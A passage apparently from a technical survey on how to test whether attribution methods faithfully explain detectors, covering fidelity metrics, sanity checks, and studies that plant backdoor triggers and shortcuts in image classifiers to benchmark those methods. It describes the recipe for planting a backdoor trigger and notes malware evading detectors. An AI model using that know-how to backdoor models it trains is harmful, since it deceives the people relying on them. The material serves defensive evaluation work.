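$$\int s(x_S, z)\,\bigl[p(z \mid x_S) - p(z)\bigr]\,dz$$

where $s$ is the detector's output, $x_S$ the known features and $z$ the possible values of the missing ones. The integral is zero if the detector ignores the missing features, and it can be large if the detector reacts strongly to unusual combinations. Theory supplies the expression, but its value depends on the particular detector, file and data. Disagreement rates between methods, which several studies have measured on security detectors, don't supply it either, since two methods can differ widely while each is exactly right about its own kind of change. To get a number, someone has to change real inputs, run the detector, and compare the outputs with what the scores predicted.

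## Fidelity metrics: tests that remove or change features

A fidelity metric scores an attribution by changing the input, running the model again and checking how well the attribution fits the result. Researchers have proposed many of these metrics, which often give conflicting results. Some use only the order of the features, some use only a few selected features, and some use the size of every score.

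### Deleting and restoring features

In the deletion test, someone removes features from the input in order of their scores, highest first, and records the model score after each step. Let $S_k$ be the $k$ highest-scored features and $x^{\setminus S}$ the input without the features in $S$. The usual summary is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{DelAUC} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{s(x^{\setminus S_{k-1}}) + s(x^{\setminus S_k})}{2}$$

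The area is small if the model score falls early, so a small area is good. Warnecke and colleagues' figures for VulDeePecker, 0.574 and 0.571, came from a test of this kind. The insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred input and restores features, highest-ranked first, so a large area is good. A closely related metric, AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), averages the drop $s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S_k})$ over the first few steps, and a high value is good.

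A good deletion score means that the model's output depends on the top-ranked features, at least when they are removed this way. The score depends only on the order of the attributions, not their sizes, so attributions of (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) and (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) for the same three features get the same result.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use even less of the attribution. They apply to a rationale $R$, which is a set of features with no scores attached, often just the top k. With $x^{R}$ for the input that keeps only the rationale, the definitions are

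$$\text{Comp}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{Suff}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

High comprehensiveness means that the output depended on the rationale. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because a low value means that the rationale alone is enough to keep the model's score up.

### Checking the size of the scores

Infidelity tests the numbers themselves. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues introduced it in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019):

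$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_i \phi_i I_i - \bigl[s(x) - s(x - I)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input. The sum is the drop the attribution predicts, the square bracket is the actual drop, and infidelity is the mean squared difference between them. Infidelity is zero when the two drops match for every change tested.

If every feature is either on or off, $I_i = 1$ means removing feature $i$, and the formula works unchanged. With raw values, the formula needs scores per unit of change. In the earlier example of a 500-kilobyte file, Integrated Gradients gave file size a score of 0.5. Multiplying that score by a removal of 500 kilobytes predicts a drop of 250, but the real drop is 0.5.

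Once someone has fixed the distribution of changes, there is a formula for the attribution with the lowest infidelity. Sarpong and Commey give it as

$$\phi^* = \mathbb{E}[I I^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,(s(x) - s(x - I))\bigr]$$

Yeh and colleagues showed that many existing methods each minimise infidelity for a particular choice of changes, so the choice of changes largely determines which method scores best.

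Correlation metrics are more forgiving. They remove many random sets $S$ of a fixed size and compute

$$\text{Corr}_S\Bigl(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{j \in S} \phi_j\Bigr)$$

A correlation near 1 means that feature sets with higher total scores cause bigger drops. An attribution whose scores are all ten times too large gets the same correlation as a correct one.

### The toy detector's results

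The toy detector's output stays at 1 if either feature goes and falls to 0 if both go, so the infidelity of its three attributions depends on whether the test includes the joint removal:

| Equally likely changes | Plain gradient (0, 0) | Shapley values (1/2, 1/2) | Integrated Gradients (2/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove $x_1$; remove $x_2$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.278 |
| Remove $x_1$; remove $x_2$; remove both | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.185 |

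With single removals only, the gradient is perfect and Integrated Gradients ranks last. Adding the joint removal puts Shapley values first and the gradient last. Shapley values and the gradient switch order when joint removals make up a fifth of the tests. The best attribution for the second row is (1/3, 1/3), with an infidelity of 0.111. None of the three methods produces this attribution, and it doesn't add up to the output.

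The other metrics also fail to identify the best attribution. For the rationale $\{x_1\}$, comprehensiveness is $1 - f(0, 1) = 0$, a complete failure, while sufficiency is $1 - f(1, 0) = 0$, a perfect score. Both results are correct because $x_1$ is sufficient for the alarm but not necessary. The deletion area is 0.75 whichever feature is removed first, so every ranking ties. The insertion area is also 0.75, which looks good for insertion but bad for deletion. When features are removed one at a time, the correlation is undefined because the drops don't vary.

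Ties like this also occur with real models. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) compared four explanation methods on models that make predictions from databases, and found cases where quite different explanations had comparable fidelity. So even when an explanation has a good fidelity score, another with a different top feature may score about as well.

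As Han and colleagues' experiment showed, a method can also score well because it resembles the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) directly optimises the area under the insertion and deletion curves. In language models, Value Zeroing scores features by zeroing them and measuring the effect on the prediction. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that this method should in theory score highest on any deletion test based on changes in probability, though its advantage may be weaker in the paper's own test, which measures how often the predicted class flips. High scores of this kind are accurate, but they may not carry over to another way of removing features, which is why *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* reports results for two removal methods.

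### Off-distribution inputs

A detector trained only on complete files has not been trained on files with their ten most important features set to zero. If its score falls on such a file, the cause may be the loss of those features or just that the file is unlike the training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much a classifier's accuracy can fall just because altered images look unfamiliar to it. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly labels 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so only about 13 of the 76 percentage points lost came from missing information that a new network couldn't make up for.

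A bad ranking can look good if the test removes features without retraining the model. Hooker and colleagues built artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and tested a ranking that put the useless ones first. Accuracy still fell quickly as they removed features in that order.

Changing the replacement values doesn't solve the problem. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that, for images, the values that remove information most effectively also push the image furthest from the training data. The insertion test has a similar problem because it starts from an unnatural image. It favours attributions that produce inputs resembling the training data in the fewest steps.

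### Three repairs and their costs

Hooker and colleagues propose their own fix, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top-scored pixels with the average colour, trains networks from scratch on the modified images and measures their accuracy. If the attribution found the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does with a random ranking. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient variant that blocks negative signals) did no better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradients, did much better.

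ROAR requires a lot of computing because it trains five networks for every method and removal level. A more serious problem for an investigator is that it tests these retrained models, not the one being investigated. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a large drop in accuracy still very likely means that the removed inputs mattered to the original model. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret. Suppose a detector relies on $x_1$, and $x_2$ carries the same information. A new detector trained without $x_1$ will learn to use $x_2$, accuracy will hold, and $x_1$ will look unimportant. ROAR also reports an average over a dataset, so it can't score the explanation of a single alarm, and a backdoor trigger that appears in very few inputs would hardly change that average.

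Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a leak in ROAR. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, so ROAR blanks out the object, and the new network learns the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad mark. They express this with mutual information, $I(A; B)$, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another. For the class $C$, the mask of removed pixels $M$ and the filled-in image $x'$,

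$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is what the test is meant to measure, and the second is the information revealed by the shape of the hole. If the hole is plainly visible in $x'$, the last term is zero and doesn't offset the second term.

Their fix, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes removed pixels harder to detect by estimating each one from its neighbours and adding a little noise. With this change, rankings of attribution methods stayed much the same with or without retraining. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which lets it test the original model and reduces computation by up to 99%. But it depends on neighbouring pixels resembling each other, and the entries in a list of app permissions have no such neighbours. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that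 both ROAR and ROAD show a persistent bias tied to how blurry an attribution map is.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the model without using the attribution, on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share $\beta$ of the whole, so that the model learns to handle missing features. The test then removes a random portion of the top-scored features, again up to a share $\beta$ of all features. With 1,000 features, $\beta = 0.1$ and an explanation that names 400 features, it removes at most 100 of the 400.

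To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues replaced growing portions of an attribution with noise, which gave them a known order from best to worst. A perfect metric's ranking would have a correlation of 1 with that order. For SmoothGrad-Squared maps on the CIFAR-100 image set, F-Fidelity scored 1 and ordinary removal 0.68. For Grad-CAM maps, F-Fidelity scored only 0.60, but ordinary removal scored −0.81 and ROAR −0.99, which means that they ranked the noisiest maps highest. These figures are for removing the top-ranked features. When the researchers removed the lowest-ranked features instead, every metric recovered the right order on these images. The known order depends on the starting attribution being good, since adding noise to a poor one doesn't necessarily make it worse.

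Like ROAR, F-Fidelity is run on a changed model, though the change is much smaller. It needs the model's weights and some training data. In a backdoor investigation, fine-tuning may also weaken the backdoor, in which case the test would be run on a model without the fault.

Developers can avoid testing a substitute model by training with masking before deployment. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to accept missing words, with no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets. The removal test then examines the model in use, provided the team fine-tuned it before the incident.

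### Randomisation checks

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is an attribution drawn as an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once, layer after layer, or in a single layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels. An attribution that hardly changes can't reflect what the model learned. For a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes when the weights do.

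*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, failed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods that passed fully, while Sarpong and Commey report that at least four passed both tests, including Integrated Gradients. The counts may differ because the sources use different criteria for what counts as a change. In some cases, the trained and randomised maps looked nearly the same but differed on a numerical measure. Sarpong and Commey list no randomisation results for LIME, KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP.

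Later work cast doubt on the main result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the choice of task confounds the comparison. If a picture contains one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both trace that object. The paper instead used pictures that combined a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and plain backpropagation both highlighted the right object for each network, so both passed. The paper still accepts that an explanation must depend on the model.

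An attribution can stay the same when the model changes and still be correct. For example, changing the toy detector's factor of 2 to 100 rightly leaves its Shapley values unchanged. A clear failure on a well-designed task is a good reason to drop a method, but passing is only weak evidence that its attributions are faithful, because a method could respond to every change in the weights and still identify the wrong feature for a particular alarm.

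### How reliable the metrics are

Most published scores are averages over many inputs, but an analyst has to judge one explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether fidelity metrics work on individual explanations. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and explained all 10,000 test images with four attribution methods. As a control, they added an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the model. They scored the results with AOPC, removing either the highest- or the lowest-ranked pixels first, and with the correlation between each pixel's score and its effect on the output. For each metric, they tried replacing removed pixels with the average colour and with random colours.

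The ranking of the methods varied widely from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which had raised agreement because it was easy to rank. For the correlation metric, alpha never exceeded 0.18.

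When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, the choice of fill values changed the ranking of the methods. The order of removal had a larger effect. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first reversed the ranking and put the edge detector among the best methods, partly because it gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour does little harm.

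For SHAP, the AOPC scores from the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A high AOPC score is good when the top-ranked pixels are removed first but bad when the bottom-ranked pixels are, so SHAP tended to look good on one test for the same images where it looked bad on the other. A simple explanation would be that both AOPC scores mostly reflect how easily the model's score for an image falls, whichever pixels are removed.

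Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network on one dataset, and they say their results show what can go wrong, not how often it does. Still, the results give an analyst little reason to rely on a method's average score when judging a single explanation.

### Confident models

The network's confidence, which was above 99% on 59% of the test images, contributed to the reversal. SHAP and one gradient method did worse than random when the test started with the pixels that had the most negative scores, but they did better than random on the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or lower.

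Removal tests can fail on a confident model in two ways. First, when the predicted probability is close to 1, even a large change in the logit barely changes the probability. If a detector reports a malware probability of 0.9999, removing a feature that contributes 4 to the logit still leaves 0.9945, so the deletion test records a drop of about 0.005 for what may be the most important feature in the file. Measuring the drop in logits fixes this.

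The other way is redundancy, as in the toy detector. Changing the scale doesn't help there, so the test has to remove features together. One metric does this by finding the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

One method for auditing explanations has trouble with confident models and a more basic problem as well. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, average a stability score and a fidelity score into a single Trust Score, and try it on 253 records of malnutrition in Madagascar. Their fidelity score for removing the top $k$ features is

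$$F_k(x) = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S_k})|}{|f(x)| + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They write that a value near 1 means that removing the top features "noticeably shifts the prediction". The formula gives the opposite. If the prediction doesn't move, the fraction is 0 and the score is 1. The paper even relies on the correct reading a few lines later, where it warns that a very confident model pushes the scores towards 1 because removals barely change its output.

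The mistake affects the findings. For the neural network, LIME scored 0.984 for fidelity after its top three features were removed, and Ralinirina and colleagues conclude that those three are "genuinely important". But removing them changed the prediction by about 1.6% on average. Removing SHAP's top three changed it by about 16%, yet SHAP got the lower fidelity score. LIME also has the higher Trust Score for this network, 0.812 to SHAP's 0.729. Using $1 - F$, which measures fidelity in the intended direction, reverses the order, giving SHAP about 0.47 and LIME 0.43.

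For XGBoost, fidelity stayed at about 0.620 whether the test removed three features or 82 of the 83. The paper attributes this to overconfidence, but a score of 0.620 means that the prediction moved by 38% on average, so the model did respond to the removals. The constant score could mean that the top three features account for nearly the whole effect, which would be a success for the explainers, or that removing any three features would have done the same. Removing random features would distinguish these explanations, but the audit doesn't include that control.

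### Choosing a test for an investigation

Since metrics disagree, someone has to justify choosing one. Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to do this. They break a fidelity metric into three parts:

- The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the test runs the model.
- The assessment rule turns the model's response to each comparison into a mark for the explanation.
- The aggregation rule combines the marks into one number.

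Infidelity uses random changes as its comparisons, the squared gap between the predicted and actual drop in the model score as its assessment rule, and the mean as its aggregation rule. The squared gap has a minus sign so that higher is better. Comprehensiveness and AOPC both use the actual drop as their assessment rule and differ only in their comparisons. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in this form and show that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. ROAR doesn't fit this form because it changes the model as well as the input.

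They also construct an example with four features in which a different attribution scores best on each of three metrics. The model score is 20, and removing the features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) matches those drops exactly and has an infidelity of 0. But when comprehensiveness and sufficiency are measured on each attribution's top two features, it scores worst of the three on both. The attribution (2, 1, 4, 3) has the best comprehensiveness, 19 against 14, because removing its top two features together lowers the score far more than their separate effects suggest. The attribution (2, 4, 3, 1) has the best sufficiency.

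Shanklin and colleagues argue that disagreements like this arise because a bare list of features doesn't specify what it claims about the model, not because of measurement error. The list could mean that the output depended on these features or that these features are enough to produce it, and one can be true while the other is false. So the explanation's use has to determine the claim, which should then determine the test. This argument is convincing for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but less so for Tomsett and colleagues' two fillings, where the claim was the same and the rankings still changed. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of filling changes the claim or introduces measurement error.

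Shanklin and colleagues use the example of the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley values. Their procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, splits the difference in score among groups of related features, and names the groups with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues assess the choice of reference profile by considering what the notice explains, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. All three support a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused this application instead of approving it. The Wells Fargo researchers' example used a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile on every measure.

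Shanklin and colleagues reach no such conclusion about features that interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when both are present, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give each feature in the interacting pair 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet fixing either feature in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either of the named reasons. Ranking features by how much the score drops when each is fixed alone would solve this case, but it fails when either of two problems is enough for the full penalty, as in the toy detector. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of method open and don't try to justify the assessment and aggregation rules.

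Investigators can make the same three choices for attack diagnosis, and the answers depend on the question:

| Question | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the detector flag this file? | The file with the named features set to values from similar harmless files | Does the alarm clear? | None: report each result for this file |
| Did added code get this malware past the detector? | The same malware without the suspected additions | Does the verdict return to "malicious"? | None: report each result for this file |
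| Is this pattern a backdoor trigger? | Clean inputs with the pattern added, and the suspect input with it removed | Does the output switch to the suspected target class, and back? | Share of clean inputs that switch, compared with random patterns of the same size |

None of these is a standard fidelity metric. The first two concern a single file, so a method's average over a dataset is of little use. All three should be judged by whether the decision changes, because a fall in score from 0.9999 to 0.9945 doesn't affect what the detector does. For an alarm, the replacement values should come from files that the detector passes with low confidence, for the same reason that a credit notice needs a reference near the threshold. The altered input should also be one that could exist, such as a program that still runs or network traffic that a real host could send.

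Joint removals matter more here than in most uses of attributions, because malware often carries several signs of malice and any one may be enough for an alarm. If the alarm persists when the investigator removes one feature at a time, those features may still matter. The next step is to remove all the named features together. If that clears the alarm, restoring them one at a time will show which are enough to bring it back. Ten named features have only 1,024 combinations, so the investigator can often test them all and doesn't need a summary score.

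## Experiments with planted backdoors and shortcuts

A removal test shows how removing features affects a model, but nobody knows beforehand which features the attribution should identify. Some researchers therefore train a model to rely on a pattern they chose, then check whether an attribution identifies it.

*What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that labels any photograph with a yellow square in the corner as a tench, a fish. Stamping the square on a photograph of a harvester changed the output to "tench", but the paper's saliency map highlights the hay.

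The design has three steps:

1. Stamp the pattern on some of the training images, change their labels to the target class, and train the model. For an image $x$, a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $M$ that is 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, the stamped image is $x' = (1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot\Delta$.
2. Confirm that the model still classifies clean images correctly and sends stamped ones to the target class.
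3. Explain the stamped images that the model gets wrong, and compare the attribution with $M$.

A planted trigger gives better ground truth than a person's labels. Someone who draws a box around the harvester records what ought to matter, but the model may have learned to use the field instead. The experimenter can run the same photograph with and without the trigger square. Since nothing else differs, the square must have caused any change in output. However, this comparison doesn't show which of the square's pixels the model uses.

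### Seven methods on 36 backdoored models

Lin and colleagues planted backdoor triggers in versions of three standard ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Eighteen models had one target class and a grey square as the trigger, which was 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide and placed either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. Another 18 had eight target classes each, with triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture. The study tested seven attribution methods: plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM (a coarse map built from the network's last convolutional layer), Guided Grad-CAM, LIME, occlusion with a sliding window, and feature ablation, which removes fixed blocks of pixels.

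For each of 100 test images, they drew a box around the most salient region and scored it in three ways:

- Intersection over union (IOU) is the area shared by the box and the trigger, divided by the area they cover together. A perfect box scores 1.
- The recovering rate is the share of images that return to their correct class when the pixels inside the box are replaced with those of the original photograph.
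- The recovering difference is the share of pixels that still differ from the original after this repair, so lower is better.

The repair puts back real pixels, which largely avoids the off-distribution inputs of ordinary removal tests.

No method had the best IOU in every case. LIME had the best recovering rate for eight of the 18 single-target models and 14 of the 18 others. However, its average IOU never exceeded 0.70, and it was 0.18 or lower for all six models with shape triggers. These IOU figures don't support the general claim that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger, which is what Lin and colleagues conclude.

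These results are compatible because neither recovery metric penalises a box for being too large. A box around the whole photograph would restore every pixel and remove the trigger. For example, on ResNet-50 with a 20-pixel corner trigger, Grad-CAM recovered every image with an IOU of 0.16. If a box contains the whole trigger, that IOU means the box is about six times the trigger's area. Such a box is still a useful lead for an investigator, but it doesn't identify the trigger.

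The trigger's position and size also affected the results. Occlusion, which moves its window in fixed steps, did much worse when the trigger could be anywhere. For 60-pixel triggers in ResNet-50, its recovering rate was 0.92 in the corner and 0.15 at random positions. For plain gradients on VGG-16, the rate fell from 0.73 to 0.24 as the corner trigger grew from 20 to 60 pixels, because the maps marked only the edges of the larger squares.

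Erasing the pixels inside even a nearly perfect box could leave the attack working. In one AlexNet example, the few trigger pixels outside the box were enough to keep the wrong label. Lin and colleagues therefore warn against relying on attributions to clean suspicious inputs. A defender who erases the highlighted region and sees no change in the output could also wrongly conclude that the attribution was misplaced.

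### How scoring choices change the ranking

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024), or BackX, replaces trigger pixels with clean ones. It starts from criteria that a reliable benchmark should meet, and warns that the post-processing of scores and the choice of which model output to explain can distort a comparison, though neither is part of the attribution method.

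The choice of which class to explain and whether to take absolute values also matters in diagnosis. Like harmless code added to malware, a trigger drops off the list of highest scores if the analyst computes attributions for the wrong class, such as "harvester" instead of "tench". Taking absolute values moves the trigger back to the top, but then the analyst can't tell whether it pushed the model towards the output or away from it. BackX compares nine methods, but not LIME, SHAP or occlusion.

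Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, found that scoring details had distorted Lin and colleagues' comparison. The original procedure took absolute values for only some of the methods, used a fixed threshold to decide which pixels were salient, and scored the bounding box instead of the pixels themselves. Ya and colleagues took absolute values for every gradient method and selected as many top-scored pixels as the trigger contains. They then compared the two procedures on small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs. These are the average ranks over four triggers, where 1 is best and 7 is worst:

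| Method | CIFAR-10, original scoring | CIFAR-10, corrected | GTSRB, original scoring | GTSRB, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.25 | 1.00 | 6.50 | 1.25 |
| Occlusion | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3.25 | 4.50 | 3.75 | 5.00 |
| Plain gradient | 5.25 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4.50 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.00 | 4.75 | 3.75 | 4.50 |
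| Grad-CAM | 6.25 | 7.00 | 6.50 | 7.00 |

Under the corrected procedure, LIME moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top, although LIME itself was unchanged. With one CIFAR-10 trigger, its intersection over union (IOU) rose from 0.002 to 0.979. The corrected procedure is fairer to the methods, but it requires the trigger's size, which an investigator doesn't know.

In the corrected results, plain gradients and guided backpropagation have the same IOU to three decimals in all eight settings. Two different methods are very unlikely to agree so exactly, so the software may have computed plain gradients for both. The figures for guided backpropagation are best ignored.

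### Triggers that generalise

Ya and colleagues' more serious objection is to treating the planted trigger as the ground truth. They searched the backdoored models for other patterns that produced the target class, generating 1,000 candidates from random starting points. Many were far from the planted trigger and worked better than it did, so a model trained on one pattern had evidently become sensitive to others.

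If the model has learned to respond to only one corner of the planted square, an attribution that marks just that corner is correct but gets a low IOU, because the mask covers the whole square. A method can also get a perfect IOU by highlighting the whole square, including the pixels that the model ignores.

When Ya and colleagues stamped six of the synthesised patterns on images instead of the planted triggers, LIME's IOU fell to between 0.07 and 0.34. They take the changed results as evidence that the benchmark is unreliable. The fall could also mean that LIME is bad at finding such patterns, which would matter a lot to an investigator. Some of the synthesised patterns may not come from the backdoor, since this kind of search can also find patterns that fool models without one.

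Ya and colleagues address this by changing how the model is trained. At each step, an inner search looks for a strong trigger that overlaps little with the planted one, and the model then learns to give the correct label when that pattern is present. They counted a synthesised trigger as matching the planted one if their intersection over union (IOU) was above 0.3, which is still a rough match. On CIFAR-10, the share of effective synthesised triggers that met this threshold rose from 42% to 100% under one search method and from 19% to 83% under another. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.7% to 78.3%, which they accept because nobody would deploy these models.

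On both datasets, LIME ranked first on the new models, occlusion second and feature ablation third, the same order as under the corrected scoring. So wide triggers are a reason to doubt a method's exact IOU, but they didn't affect which methods did best in this comparison.

### Sixteen methods and an edge detector

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested more methods and got a less encouraging result. They used patch triggers 64 pixels wide, covering about 8% of a 224-pixel-wide image. One was a smiley emoji that made the network classify any picture as a bullfrog. They ran 16 attribution methods from a standard software library on a backdoored ResNet-50 and VGG-19, over 100 images, and measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each attribution map and the trigger's mask. Like Tomsett and colleagues, they included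 an edge detector as a control.

Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling were somewhat better on average. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP were not among them.

Trigger generalisation could have lowered these scores, but probably not by enough to explain them. If a model used only half of the patch, a map that marked exactly that half would still have a correlation of about 0.69 with the full mask. An edge detector, which marks outlines all over the picture, should score far below that.

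LIME came first in Ya and colleagues' corrected ranking but did only modestly better than an edge detector here. Methods that remove blocks of pixels do best when the blocks fit the trigger, and the fit depends on the image size, the trigger and the software's settings. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion is known to have trouble with small features, large features and sets of features, so its good results here are evidence only about patches of roughly this size.

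### When the trigger is unknown

In all these tests, the attribution method received an image that contained the trigger, and the scorer knew where the trigger was. An investigator who has the input that caused a failure is in a similar position, but doesn't know which part of the input is responsible and so can't score the attribution the same way. Someone auditing a model before any failure may have no input that contains the trigger, in which case an attribution can't mark it.

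Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this harder task with planted shortcuts. A shortcut is a dataset quirk that a model can learn to rely on, like the "QQSV" string in the malware experiments. In their example, an engineer receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

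The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. For the shortcut models, the training images in one class had a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model used the shortcut, the researchers added it to images that the model hadn't assigned to that class and counted how many it then did. A model counted as a shortcut model if more than 85% of these images switched to the class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut and class.

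They then compared the maps from four gradient methods using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. They treat values above 0.75 as high, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. These are the ranges across the four methods for the tag:

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map and the tag's true location (images with the tag) | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
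| Normal model's map and the tag's true location (images with the tag) | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Shortcut model's map and normal model's map (images without the tag) | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The first row is encouraging for someone who already suspects the tag and has images that contain it, but the second row shows that the maps also highlighted the tag for models that ignored it. With plain gradients on dog breeds, the normal model's map matched the tag slightly better (0.76) than the shortcut model's (0.71). A map that highlights a conspicuous object is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the object. Deleting the object and rerunning the model is a better test.

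The third row gives results for a simulated engineer who has only clean images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from these results that the maps give no warning of an unknown shortcut. That conclusion fits guided backpropagation, which has the highest values. For the other three methods, the values are mostly weak by the paper's own scale, so the two models' maps did differ. Judging whether that difference is meaningful would require comparing it with the difference between two normal models trained from different random starts.

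The blurred background was harder to find, even when its presence was known. Similarity to its true location ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the tasks. However, another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92, apparently for the same measure on hand X-rays, so this result needs checking.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment. Only some participants learned about possible shortcuts beforehand. With no explanation, the median rating for a shortcut model was 4 out of 5. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants knew about the possible shortcuts. The maps made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the model. The only group that rejected it had been told about the shortcuts and used a concept-based method, which measures how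 strongly a class depends on a concept the user names.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps may contain evidence of a shortcut that people overlook. For each of three shortcuts (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell whether a single explanation came from a shortcut model or a normal one. They tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

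With Integrated Gradients maps, the classifier was 72% to 83% accurate on one set of shapes and 99% to 100% accurate on the other. On the second set, its accuracy stayed above 98% even for images that lacked the shortcut and belonged to unaffected classes, where a person sees nothing unusual.

This result shows that shortcut training can leave traces in the maps, but it's less help with an unknown shortcut than the paper's title suggests. The classifier was trained on 70 models with the same shortcut it later had to detect. An investigator who could build those models would already know what to look for. The classifier may also have picked up some other effect of the two training procedures. A convincing follow-up would train it on some shortcuts and test it on others.

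Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measure. In a toy task, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the shortcut's true location, where a perfect map scores 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, report a similarity close to zero between random images. The two teams probably scaled their maps differently, which changes structural similarity a great deal. The 0.965 therefore doesn't refute the figures for the hospital tag, but such figures need a random map for comparison.

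### Searching for a trigger without an example

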